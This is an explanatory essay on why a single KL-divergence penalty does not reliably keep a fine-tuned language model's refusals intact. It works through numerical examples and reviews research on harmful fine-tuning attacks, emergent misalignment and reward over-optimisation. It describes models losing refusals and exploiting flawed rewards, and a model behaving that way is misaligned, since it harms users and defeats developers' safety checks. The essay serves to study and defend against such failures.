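# Why a global KL penalty can be both too strict and too weak for keeping a fine-tuned model safe

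## What the KL penalty measures when an aligned model is fine-tuned

Fine-tuning trains an existing language model further on data from a narrower domain, such as contract law or a company's own code. Developers usually start from a model that already follows instructions and refuses dangerous requests, and the extra training can weaken those refusals. One common precaution is a penalty that grows as the new model's outputs differ more from the original's. Developers usually measure this difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and a single such penalty, averaged over all the training prompts, is called a global KL penalty. The argument against relying on it is that one average can block the change the developer wants in the domain while still letting behaviour change greatly on rare prompts where safety is at stake. Whether this argument is right depends on what the penalty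 adds up.

### Models, alignment and two ways of training

Given a prompt $x$ and the response so far, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The probability of a whole response $y$, written $\pi(y \mid x)$, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over responses to each prompt, and fine-tuning moves probability from some responses to others.

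"Aligned" has no single agreed meaning. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, adopted the criterion that a model should be helpful, honest and harmless. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) gives a narrower standard for safety, under which the model complies with ordinary safe prompts and refuses harmful ones.

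Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on prompts paired with finished responses, making those responses more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own responses, a scoring rule assigns each one a number (the reward), and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The scores can come indirectly from people. Ouyang and colleagues had about 40 contractors write demonstrations and rank model outputs, trained a second network (the reward model) to predict the rankings, and then optimised the language model against that network's scores. For tasks with checkable answers, a program can instead assign 1 if the mathematical answer is right or the code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

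### KL divergence in nats

For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same outcomes,

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y)\,\ln\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}.$$

The KL divergence of $P$ from $Q$ compares how probable each outcome is under the two distributions. It takes the logarithm of the outcome's probability under $P$ divided by its probability under $Q$, then averages this over outcomes drawn from $P$. The unit is the nat if the logarithm is natural. The divergence is zero only when the distributions are identical.

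Suppose a coding assistant has just two possible responses to some prompt, a solution in Python and a solution in Rust. The original model gives Python with probability 0.9 and Rust with 0.1. After fine-tuning the split is even. The divergence of the tuned model from the original is

$$0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.9} + 0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.1} \approx -0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51 \text{ nats}.$$

If fine-tuning goes further and reverses the original odds, so that Rust has 0.9, the figure rises to about 1.76 nats.

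Relabeling the two responses "refuses" and "complies" changes none of the numbers. KL divergence measures how far probability has moved, not whether the move was good. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, likewise describe the penalty as "agnostic to the type of behavior change".

What the KL penalty measures depends on which distribution comes first. Reverse KL puts the tuned model first and averages over its responses, so it penalizes the tuned model for giving responses that the original would rarely give. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) calls this the de facto standard in preference training. Forward KL puts the original first and averages over the original's responses, so it penalizes the tuned model for dropping responses that the original would give.

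### The penalised objectives

In reinforcement learning with a global KL penalty, training looks for the model that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average, $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of training prompts, and $r(x,y)$ is the reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$. The tuned model is $\pi_\theta$, with $\theta$ standing for its adjustable weights. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the frozen copy of the aligned model from which fine-tuning starts. The number $\beta$ is the penalty strength, and it works as an exchange rate: at $\beta = 0.1$, ten nats of divergence cost as much as one unit of reward. (A KL cap, which sets an upper limit on average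 KL instead of a price, is the constrained counterpart.)

This objective has a known best solution for each prompt, if the model is flexible enough to reach it. Lambert, in *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, a lecture on post-training, calls it the reward-tilted reference:

$$\pi_\star(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

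where $Z(x)$ rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. Take the coding assistant again, with a reward of 1 for Rust and 0 for Python. At $\beta = 1$ the odds of Rust grow by a factor of $e$, and its probability goes from 10% to about 23%. At $\beta = 0.1$ the factor is $e^{10}$, roughly 22,000, and Rust takes more than 99.9%. Two responses with equal reward keep their original odds against each other at any $\beta$.

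Supervised fine-tuning has no reward, so the penalty joins the ordinary training loss, and training looks for the model that minimises

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\ln \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] \;+\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The data $\mathcal{D}$ now consist of prompts with their demonstrated responses, and the first term falls as the tuned model gives those responses more probability. Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026) write the loss in this form in *Learning to Stay Safe*, and also weight the first term. Kaczér and colleagues use the same structure, with a penalty strength $\lambda$ of 0.1 in their main experiments.

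Both penalties are averages of averages, and the outermost average is taken only over the training prompts. A type of prompt that makes up one percent of the training data therefore gets one percent of the weight, and a type that never occurs in the data gets none.

For each prompt there is then an average over responses. Nobody can sum over every possible response, so in reinforcement learning the trainer samples one from the tuned model, computes its log-probability under both models and subtracts. That difference splits into a sum over the response's $T$ tokens:

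$$\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})},$$

where $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it. Implementations often apply the penalty in these pieces. In the pipeline that *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) describes, the reward model's score arrives only on the last token, while every token has its own KL charge.

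Supervised training differs in which text the penalty is computed on, and the formula does not show this. Kaczér and colleagues compute the penalty on the training data, using the probabilities that the original and tuned models assign to it. The penalty therefore compares the models on the text of the demonstrations, not on responses that the tuned model would write itself.

Many implementations also divide the KL by the number of tokens, which makes raw KL figures hard to compare across papers. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, aimed for a KL of 8 nats per response in one experiment with 24-token continuations, or a third of a nat per token.

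### What the penalty was for

The KL penalty was in use before chatbots were trained for safety. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) applied it to a network that had learned to write melodies from data. They wanted to improve the melodies by reinforcement learning, with rules of music theory as the reward. But such rules capture only part of what makes a tune good, and unrestrained training on them would overwrite what the network had learned from real music. So they kept a frozen copy of the network and penalised KL divergence from it. They also used the method to generate drug-like molecules.

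Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to a pretrained language model, OpenAI's GPT-2, and gave several reasons for the penalty. It keeps outputs varied and stops the model from moving too far from the range where the learned reward is valid. In their style tasks, it also had to keep the text coherent and on topic, because the human raters judged only style. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) repeated the first two reasons. Ouyang and colleagues gave only one, "to mitigate overoptimization of the reward model".

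Over-optimisation happens because a reward model is only a proxy for what people want. With enough training against this proxy, the score keeps rising while real quality stalls or falls. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) measures training effort as KL from the reference model and describes a budget beyond which true performance can plateau or degrade.

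The penalty may not do even this job well. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) reports experiments in which a separate "gold" reward model stood in for true quality. The gold score depended only on the tuned model's KL distance from its starting point, whatever the penalty strength, so adding a penalty had the same effect as stopping the training early. The experimenters set the penalty to zero for the rest of their reinforcement-learning runs.

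InstructGPT offers another early hint that the KL penalty may not be enough to preserve a model's other abilities. Its models were trained with the penalty, yet they did worse than GPT-3 on several standard language tasks, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues, whose work made the penalty standard, greatly reduced these declines by adding a separate term that rewarded the model for predicting text from its original pretraining data. Some of the damage may have come from an earlier step, though, because the penalty tied the model to a supervised fine-tune of GPT-3 rather than to GPT-3 itself.

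Verifiable rewards remove much of the original motive for a KL penalty, because a checker for mathematical answers is harder to exploit than a reward model. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes KL penalties in such training as optional. Lambert reports that many recipes for reasoning models omit them, and that the recipes for GLM-5 and Kimi K2 through K3, recent models from two Chinese developers, have no KL penalty towards a reference model.

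### How safety retention became part of its job

The reference model in the 2019 and 2020 experiments continued passages from books or summarised Reddit posts, and it had no safety training worth preserving. A developer who adapts a chat model today starts from one that already refuses harmful requests. The same penalty therefore seems to help preserve safety as well, because a tuned model that stays close to the original should keep refusing those requests.

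Defences now commonly use this reasoning. The survey *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2024) groups methods that keep the fine-tuned model near the aligned one under "distance regularization". Goel and colleagues write that existing defences rely mainly on fixed constraints of this sort, most commonly KL penalties. They object that a weak penalty fails to preserve safety, while a strong one hampers learning the task.

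In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) give the most explicit theory in favour of the KL penalty. They study the penalised objective with verifiable rewards and show that, for any prompt, the probability of a safe response can change by at most the square root of the chi-squared divergence (not the KL divergence) between the tuned and reference models on that prompt. They also show that if task success is statistically independent of safety, the optimal solution leaves safety unchanged. Their derivation of the second result works for every positive $\beta$, so the protection in that case comes mostly from the independence and hardly depends on the size of the penalty. In their experiments, models trained this way on mathematics and code kept or improved their safety scores.

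Safety retention is how much of the reference model's safety behaviour the tuned model keeps. To measure it, researchers give both models the same safety prompts, such as requests for hate speech or for help with violence, and have a judge (a trained classifier or another language model) mark each response as safe or unsafe. The share marked unsafe is the unsafe rate, also called the attack success rate or harmfulness rate. Cho and colleagues use five prompt sets of between 40 and 1,000 items and the classifier from HarmBench, a standard safety test. Researchers compare the two models' rates because reference models differ in how safe they are to begin with. In Goel and colleagues' tests, Llama-3.1-8B began at 0.33% and Qwen2.5-3B at 8.72%. Supervised fine-tuning on harmful examples, with no defence, raised both to about 97%.

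Fine-tuning on benign data can also make a model somewhat less safe. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) treats this decline as forgetting, in which new learning overwrites old. It also reports that adding too many safety examples to the training mix can make a model reject harmless queries. The unsafe rate cannot detect this problem, because a model that refuses every query has an unsafe rate of zero.

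Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrow data from one domain. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they trained models to answer coding requests with code that contained hidden security holes. The models then answered questions unrelated to code with harmful content, including racist remarks and suggestions of self-harm. Following their method, Kaczér and colleagues put 24 open-ended questions to the model (eight questions in three formats each), and a judge model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 on alignment and above 50 on coherence, a threshold that excludes gibberish. By this test, Qwen2.5-7B gave misaligned answers 0.08% of the time before fine-tuning and 25% of the time after training on subtly harmful legal advice. The test questions are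 not requests for anything dangerous, so a developer who checks only refusals can miss this damage.

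## The argument in four premises and one numerical example

The argument against relying on a global KL penalty for safety has four premises:

1. One number, the penalty strength or the KL cap, governs divergence on every kind of prompt.
2. The domain shift that the developer wants costs a lot of KL.
3. Safety prompts make up a tiny share of the prompts in the average.
4. Fine-tuning does change the model's behaviour on safety prompts.

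The conclusion is that no single setting of that number both leaves room for the domain shift and guarantees safety retention.

The argument depends on the word "guarantees". A cap guarantees safety only if every model that satisfies it is safe, including the worst one. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) use this worst case in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*. They train an aligned model so that the lowest expected reward among all models within a given average KL of it stays high. Their limit applies to the average over prompts, not to each prompt, so a fine-tuned model can change a great deal on the prompts of its new task. It can change just as freely on any other small group of prompts, including harmful requests.

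### From a cap to a flip in behaviour

Suppose a company fine-tunes an aligned model, and out of every 1,000 training prompts, 999 belong to the domain and one is a safety prompt. The domain shift requires 10 nats per response, and the company sets a KL cap of 10 nats. A cap makes the arithmetic simpler than a penalty would because it fixes the total. In practice the two can be close. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) notes that trainers often adjust $\beta$ during training to hold the KL near a target, and the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes much research as a study of how to use a "KL budget".

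Before fine-tuning, the model complies with 1% of harmful requests. Afterwards it complies with 90%. If responses count only as "complies" or "refuses", the divergence of the tuned model from the reference model on safety prompts is

$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.01} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.99} \approx 4.05 - 0.23 = 3.82 \text{ nats}.$$

Real models have many ways to comply and many ways to refuse, so the true divergence can be larger. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, split the KL over whole responses into three parts. In this example, the first is the two-outcome figure just calculated. The second measures how the mix of compliant responses has changed, weighted by how often the tuned model complies, and the third does the same for refusals. Neither the second nor the third can be negative, so 3.82 nats is a minimum.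 The tuned model attains it if it complies more often but keeps the reference model's odds between any two compliant responses and between any two refusals. The minimum also holds when compliance rates vary across safety prompts, provided they average 1% for the reference model and 90% for the tuned model, because this variation can raise the divergence but not lower it.

Safety prompts are 0.1% of the total, so the flip adds $0.001 \times 3.82 \approx 0.0038$ nats to the average. Adding the domain gives

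$$0.999 \times 10 + 0.001 \times 3.82 \approx 9.99 + 0.0038 = 9.9938 \text{ nats},$$

which is under the cap. The domain shift leaves 0.01 nats over, more than two and a half times what the flip costs. Even a model that complied with every harmful request would fit. That would cost at least $\ln(1/0.01) \approx 4.61$ nats on each safety prompt, or 0.0046 in the average.

The result holds even if the flip adds more than the minimum KL. If the tuned model also takes on the domain's style when it answers harmful requests, and this adds another 10 nats on those responses, the total comes to 10.0038 nats, just over the cap. Reducing the domain shift from 10 nats per response to 9.996 would bring the model back under the cap, and the company probably wouldn't notice the difference.

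A model can therefore stay within the cap, complete the domain shift and comply with nine in ten harmful requests. The arithmetic does not show that training would produce such a model. Which of the models within the cap training reaches depends on the data, the reward and how far a weight change made for one kind of prompt affects the others. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024), an agent trained from the Mixtral language model was limited to a total KL divergence of 20 nats per episode. It used enough of them early on to switch to saying nothing, a simple policy that was unlikely at the start. With a limit of 10 nats, it used almost all of them on the same switch and only partly managed it. The reward in that experiment favoured silence, whereas a reward for well-drafted contracts does not directly favour compliance with harmful requests. The claim that training on contracts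 changes how a model responds to harmful requests therefore needs separate evidence.

### From a guarantee back to a cap

The calculation also runs backwards. Say the company wants to guarantee that the tuned model complies with at most 5% of harmful requests, and wants this guarantee from the average KL alone. Moving from 1% to 5% costs at least

$$0.05\ln\frac{0.05}{0.01} + 0.95\ln\frac{0.95}{0.99} \approx 0.0805 - 0.0392 = 0.0413 \text{ nats}$$

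on safety prompts. A cap on the average leaves open where the divergence occurs, so the company has to allow for the case in which all of it falls on safety prompts. The cap must therefore be no more than

$$0.001 \times 0.0413 \approx 0.00004 \text{ nats}.$$

The domain shift accounts for 9.99 nats of the average. This is about 242,000 times the cap that guarantees safety (0.0000413 nats), so that cap is far too small to allow the domain shift.

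The share of 0.1% is an assumption of the example, and the result changes in proportion to it:

| Safety prompts' share | Cost of the flip to 90%, in the average (nats) | Cap that guarantees at most 5% (nats) | Domain's requirement divided by that cap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.38 | 0.0041 | 2,200 |
| 1% | 0.038 | 0.00041 | 24,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.0038 | 0.000041 | 240,000 |
| 0.01% | 0.00038 | 0.0000041 | 2,400,000 |

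Mixing more safety prompts into the training data helps, but even at 10% the cap is 2,200 times too small, because rarity explains only part of the gap. In the original example, the small share of safety prompts accounts for a factor of 1,000. The remaining factor of about 240 is the ratio of the 10 nats the domain needs to the 0.0413 nats safety allows.

That second factor would remain without any averaging over prompts. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) states the training problem with a cap that applies to each prompt separately. A cap of 10 nats would still permit the flip, which needs only 3.82. A cap of 0.0413 nats would limit compliance to 5%, but it would also leave the domain about 1/240 of the KL it needs. The conflict therefore starts with using one number for prompts that need very different amounts of change, and averaging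 makes it much worse.

### Which premises are mathematical and which are empirical

The first premise and the weighting of prompts by their share both follow from how the objective is written. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, prove more generally that a limit on average degradation can hold while a fixed fraction of prompts degrades badly, as long as that fraction times the size of the damage stays under the limit. Their average covers only safety prompts, so a developer who measured only those could still miss a badly damaged subset.

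The share of harmful requests depends on the dataset. A file of contracts or network specifications may contain none, and then this arithmetic guarantees nothing about the model's behaviour on harmful requests, however small the cap on average KL. Two papers that derive KL bounds on behaviour include similar warnings about their own results. *ThinkSafe* (2026) does not claim that preservation carries over to a different prompt distribution. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, say that small KL values logged under one system prompt do not bound the unsafe rate without that prompt.

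How much KL the domain shift uses has to be measured. Ten nats is a large change in one sense, because it is enough for the fine-tuned model to always give a kind of response that the reference model gives only once in about 22,000 attempts. Spread over a 200-token answer, though, it is 0.05 nats per token. Sabbaghi and colleagues fine-tuned safety-trained models of several sizes on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, with a wide range of training settings and no KL penalty. Most runs ended within 0.3 nats per token of the starting model, and that upper limit is six times the example's figure. Both safety and helpfulness rewards fell as the KL grew.

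What training spends may be more than the task requires. *RL's Razor* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning matched supervised fine-tuning on new tasks while forgetting less, and that the KL measured on the new task predicted the amount of forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) likewise measured smaller KL for GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method, than for supervised fine-tuning. The theoretical minimum can be lower still when the reference model already does the task some of the time. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) applies the two-outcome formula to mathematics, with correct and incorrect solutions as the outcomes. By that formula, raising a model's success rate on a problem from 20% to 95% requires only

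$$0.95\ln\frac{0.95}{0.20} + 0.05\ln\frac{0.05}{0.80} \approx 1.34 \text{ nats}.$$

If the whole domain were like this, the second premise would be much weaker. But the cap that guarantees at most 5% compliance would still be about 32,000 times too small, so the conclusion holds even if the domain shift requires far less KL divergence than the example assumes. Experiments are still needed to determine whether a penalty at ordinary strengths blocks learning in practice.

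The conclusion about guarantees follows without the fourth premise, that fine-tuning changes behaviour on safety prompts, but the missing guarantee would matter little if that premise were false. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) provide the best-known evidence for it in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They tested models on 330 harmful instructions, had GPT-4 score each response from 1 to 5 for harm, and measured the share that scored 5. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo for five passes over 100 harmful examples raised this share from 1.8% to 91.8%, close to the flip in the numerical example.

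That was a deliberate attack, but fine-tuning on ordinary instruction data (the Alpaca dataset) also raised the same measure, from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7b-Chat. These experiments used no KL penalty, so they show how fine-tuning affects safety when the training objective doesn't keep the model close to its starting point.

If we treat the GPT-3.5 Turbo rates on Alpaca as probabilities, the milder damage (a rise from 5.5% to 31.8%) requires a KL divergence of at least about 0.34 nats on safety prompts, less than a tenth of what the flip requires. This conversion is rough because Qi and colleagues generated responses without random sampling. If safety prompts make up 0.1% of all prompts, the rise would add about 0.0003 nats to the average.

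Later work also finds that fine-tuning reduces safety, by amounts that vary with the model and data. In *Alleviating the Fear of Losing Alignment in LLM Fine-tuning* (2025), fine-tuning without any harmful examples raised the harmful rate from 11.7% to 21.3% for Mistral 7B and from 2.4% to 4.7% for Qwen 7B. With enough harmful examples in the training data, the rate passed 50% on every dataset and model tested. *SafeCOMM* (2025) found that supervised fine-tuning on telecommunications data consistently degraded safety.

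The premise does not hold everywhere, and the safety scores of Cho and colleagues' models are a counterexample. There is also some reason to think that less divergence on the new task means less damage elsewhere, which would favour a tighter global penalty even without a guarantee. But the relationship is loose. Across the models, methods and datasets in *Retaining by Doing*, KL had a correlation of 0.52 with losses on other tasks, and a larger KL did not always mean more forgetting.

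## Whether a KL penalty works as a shared budget

The first premise treats the penalty strength and the KL cap as one number that governs divergence on every prompt, but they work differently. A cap is a shared budget, so nats used on one prompt are no longer available for another, and a domain shift can use up the budget. A fixed penalty strength subtracts $\beta$ from the objective for each nat of divergence on a prompt, whatever happens on other prompts, so a domain shift doesn't reduce the divergence available elsewhere.

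### From a cap to a price

With a cap of $\varepsilon$ nats, training looks for the model with the highest average reward among those whose average KL is at most $\varepsilon$. The standard way to solve such a problem is to subtract the amount by which KL exceeds the cap, multiplied by a number $\lambda \geq 0$ called the Lagrange multiplier:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \lambda\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x))\big] - \varepsilon\Big).$$

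Since $\varepsilon$ is a constant, this is the penalised objective with $\lambda$ in place of $\beta$. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the KL penalty in these terms, and *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) proves the equivalence for a related KL limit. If the limit excludes the best unrestricted model, some positive multiplier gives the same best model as the limit does, and that model is exactly at the limit. If the best unrestricted model already satisfies the limit, the multiplier is zero and the limit has no effect.

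The multiplier also equals the extra average reward from raising the cap by one nat, and it is the same for every prompt. Suppose the cap stays fixed and the domain reward starts to pull more prompts away from the reference model. At the old multiplier, the average KL would exceed the cap, so the multiplier has to rise, and it rises for safety prompts too. Competition for a fixed budget therefore protects safety prompts. They are at risk when the developer raises the cap to make room for the domain.

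### The best solution for each prompt

The penalised objective is an average over prompts. If a model could set its responses to each prompt independently, training could solve each prompt as a separate problem. For one prompt $x$ and any candidate distribution $q$ over responses, writing $r$ as $\beta \ln e^{r/\beta}$ and combining the logarithms gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = -\beta \sum_y q(y)\ln\frac{q(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}} = \beta \ln Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_\star).$$

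Here $\pi_\star$ is the reward-tilted reference, obtained by multiplying the reference probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$ and dividing by the sum of the products, $Z(x)$. The term $\beta \ln Z(x)$ does not depend on $q$, and the last KL is zero only when $q = \pi_\star$, so $\pi_\star$ is the unique best solution. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives this proof and notes that each prompt's problem can be solved separately. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the result to control theory in 2005 and 2007 and says the fine-tuning literature largely rediscovered it.

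A safety prompt's share of the training data does not affect the optimal policy, as long as the share is not zero. The share multiplies both the prompt's reward and its KL penalty, so it cancels. If every response to a prompt earns the same reward, the factor $e^{r/\beta}$ also cancels, leaving $\pi_\star = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. This happens, for example, when a program that checks contract clauses gives zero to every response to a request for a bomb recipe. In the ideal case, then, behaviour on such prompts does not change for any positive $\beta$, however large the domain shift is.

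This is a good reply to the numerical example, in which a model flipped from refusing to complying while staying under its cap. Such a model is permitted, but with a positive price and a flat reward it is not the best one. (The formula does not apply to supervised fine-tuning, although its penalised loss also splits by prompt.)

### What a small error in the reward does

The reply depends on compliant responses and refusals getting the same reward on safety prompts. Suppose a reward model has learned to prefer thorough answers and gives a compliant response 0.5 more than a refusal. The odds of complying grow by a factor of $e^{0.5/\beta}$. The reference model complies with 1% of harmful requests, or odds of 1 to 99. At $\beta = 0.1$ the factor is $e^5 \approx 148$, so the odds become about 1.5 to 1 and compliance rises to about 60%. At $\beta = 1$ the factor is 1.65 and compliance stays under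 2%.

| Penalty strength β | Compliance if complying earns 0.5 more | Largest advantage that keeps compliance at or below 5% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.6% | 1.65 |
| 0.1 | 60% | 0.165 |
| 0.01 | over 99.9% | 0.0165 |
| 0.001 | over 99.9% | 0.00165 |

A large penalty coefficient $\beta$ limits the harm from large errors in the reward, but the domain may require a smaller one. Suppose the domain needs a kind of response that the reference model gives about once in 22,000 attempts, and its reward is 1 higher than that of any other response. At $\beta = 1$, the tuned model would give it only about once in 8,000 attempts. To get it 90% of the time, the developer has to lower $\beta$ to about 0.082. The 0.5 error then raises compliance with harmful requests to about 82%. Although each prompt is a separate problem, the domain affects safety because the same $\beta$ applies to every prompt.

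A cap on KL gives a similar result. With the same domain and reward error, a 5-nat cap is equivalent to a KL penalty with a coefficient of about 0.097. The model gives the wanted domain response about 57% of the time and complies with about 63% of harmful requests. The 10-nat cap from the numerical example allows both the full domain shift and full compliance, so the equivalent coefficient is zero. Any reward advantage for complying then raises compliance to 100%. If refusing and complying earn equal reward, the objective does not favour keeping the refusals.

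A penalty can't correct the reward error. The Wasserstein paper calls it "a last-resort hedge", because training still maximises the wrong reward within the smaller range of models the penalty permits. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves a related limit for rewards that come from an automatic checker. A method that uses only the training record (the prompts, the sampled responses, the checker's verdicts and anything computed from these) can't guarantee fewer wrong-but-accepted responses without also risking a loss of correct ones. This is because the record doesn't show which accepted responses are correct, and an update that helps if one set of them is correct hurts if a different set is.

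They apply this limit to regularisation too, because it restricts updates without adding information about correctness. I think the limit is less severe for safety retention than it sounds, because an aligned reference model contains information about which responses are safe. A higher $\beta$ preserves more of that information, along with more of the reference model's other behaviour.

### Controllers that hold a KL target

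Many developers don't fix $\beta$ at all. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same $\beta$ and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL values, which made them hard to compare. In some experiments they therefore chose a KL target and let a simple controller adjust $\beta$ during training:

$$e_t = \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL}_t - \mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{target}}},\,-0.2,\,0.2\right), \qquad \beta_{t+1} = \beta_t\,(1 + 0.1\,e_t).$$

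The error $e_t$ is the relative difference from the target, limited to 20% in either direction, so $\beta$ changes by at most 2% per update and takes at least 117 updates to increase tenfold. The KL targets were 6 nats for vividly descriptive continuations of a text and 10 nats for cheerful ones. The two summarisation tasks used fixed $\beta$ values of 0.1 and 0.03.

A controller that adjusts $\beta$ to keep average KL near a target makes the penalty work as a shared budget again. When the domain shift pushes average KL above the target, $\beta$ rises for every prompt, including the safety prompts that did not cause the overshoot. When average KL is below the target, as it is at the start of training, $\beta$ falls for every prompt. The safety prompts themselves have almost no influence on $\beta$. In the numerical example, the flip to 90% compliance adds 0.0038 nats to an average of 10,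 and the controller would raise $\beta$ by about 0.004% per update in response.

Tightening the penalty also keeps the model from adapting to contract drafting. A developer who finds that the model has stopped improving on contracts will probably raise the target or lower $\beta$, which weakens the penalty on harmful requests by the same factor as on contracts. The developer won't see this side effect in the contract-drafting scores.

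### Shared weights

So far safety prompts have moved only when their own reward was wrong. That follows from treating each prompt as a separate problem, and real models don't work that way, because the same weights produce the responses to every prompt. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, use a known formula for the effect. For $N$ equally common prompts, exact gradients and no KL penalty, the log-probability of response $y$ to prompt $x$ changes at the rate

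$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln \pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x'} \mathrm{Cov}_{y'\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x')}\Big[r(x',y'),\;K\big((x,y),(x',y')\big)\Big].$$

The quantity $K$ measures how much a change in the weights that makes $y'$ more likely on prompt $x'$ also makes $y$ more likely on prompt $x$. If every response to a safety prompt gets the same reward, that prompt's own term in the sum is zero, because a constant has zero covariance with any variable. The terms from domain prompts can still be nonzero. Training on contracts can therefore change the model's response to a harmful request even if the reward favors no response to that request.

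A KL penalty replaces the reward $r$ with $r - \beta \ln(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. The penalty term for the safety prompt then opposes the drift, but it is zero at the start of training because the two models are still identical, and its weight is only $1/N$.

An identity in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) shows how weak this opposition can be. On any prompt, a model falls short of the best achievable score by exactly $\beta$ times its KL divergence from the ideal solution. With a flat reward, the ideal solution is the reference model, so at $\beta = 0.1$ the flip lowers the score by $0.1 \times 3.82 \approx 0.38$ on each safety prompt. If one prompt in a thousand is a safety prompt, the average score falls by only 0.00038. A weight change that causes the flip would still improve the objective if it also produced a net gain equal to four more correct answers per 10,000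 domain prompts. The rarity of safety prompts therefore matters when prompts share weights, even though it cancels out of the ideal solution.

This trade arises only if the model can't easily have both the domain gain and the refusals. A large model may well be capable of both, and the penalty could then restore the refusals with enough training, but training often stops before that point. Ziegler and colleagues found a significant gap between their trained models and an estimate of the ideal solution after two million sampled continuations, which more training largely closed. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) adds that many practical algorithms optimise an approximation to the penalised objective.

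Li and colleagues isolated the influence of shared weights in a small transformer (about 100,000 parameters) that learned single-digit multiplication. Their checker accepted the right product and also one wrong answer per prompt. They varied how many of the 64 prompts had the same accepted wrong answer, and measured what fraction of rewarded answers were wrong. The ideal solution leaves this fraction unchanged. In the trained model, it fell from about 13% to 2.5% when each wrong answer was accepted on only one prompt, and rose to 16% (with wide variation between runs) when all the prompts accepted the same one. At a higher learning rate, the 16% figure rose by a further 57 percentage points.

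They then gave each prompt its own copy of the model, and the results for one prompt no longer depended on which answers were accepted for others. A KL penalty of $\beta = 0.3$ also brought the model back to the ideal solution in the single-prompt case, but accuracy fell from 97.8% to 82.1%, because here the drift had been removing wrong answers. The experiment used arithmetic, so it is little guide to how large such effects would be on refusals in a large model. Emergent misalignment, where narrow training changes answers to unrelated questions, suggests that they can be large.

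### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards as a test

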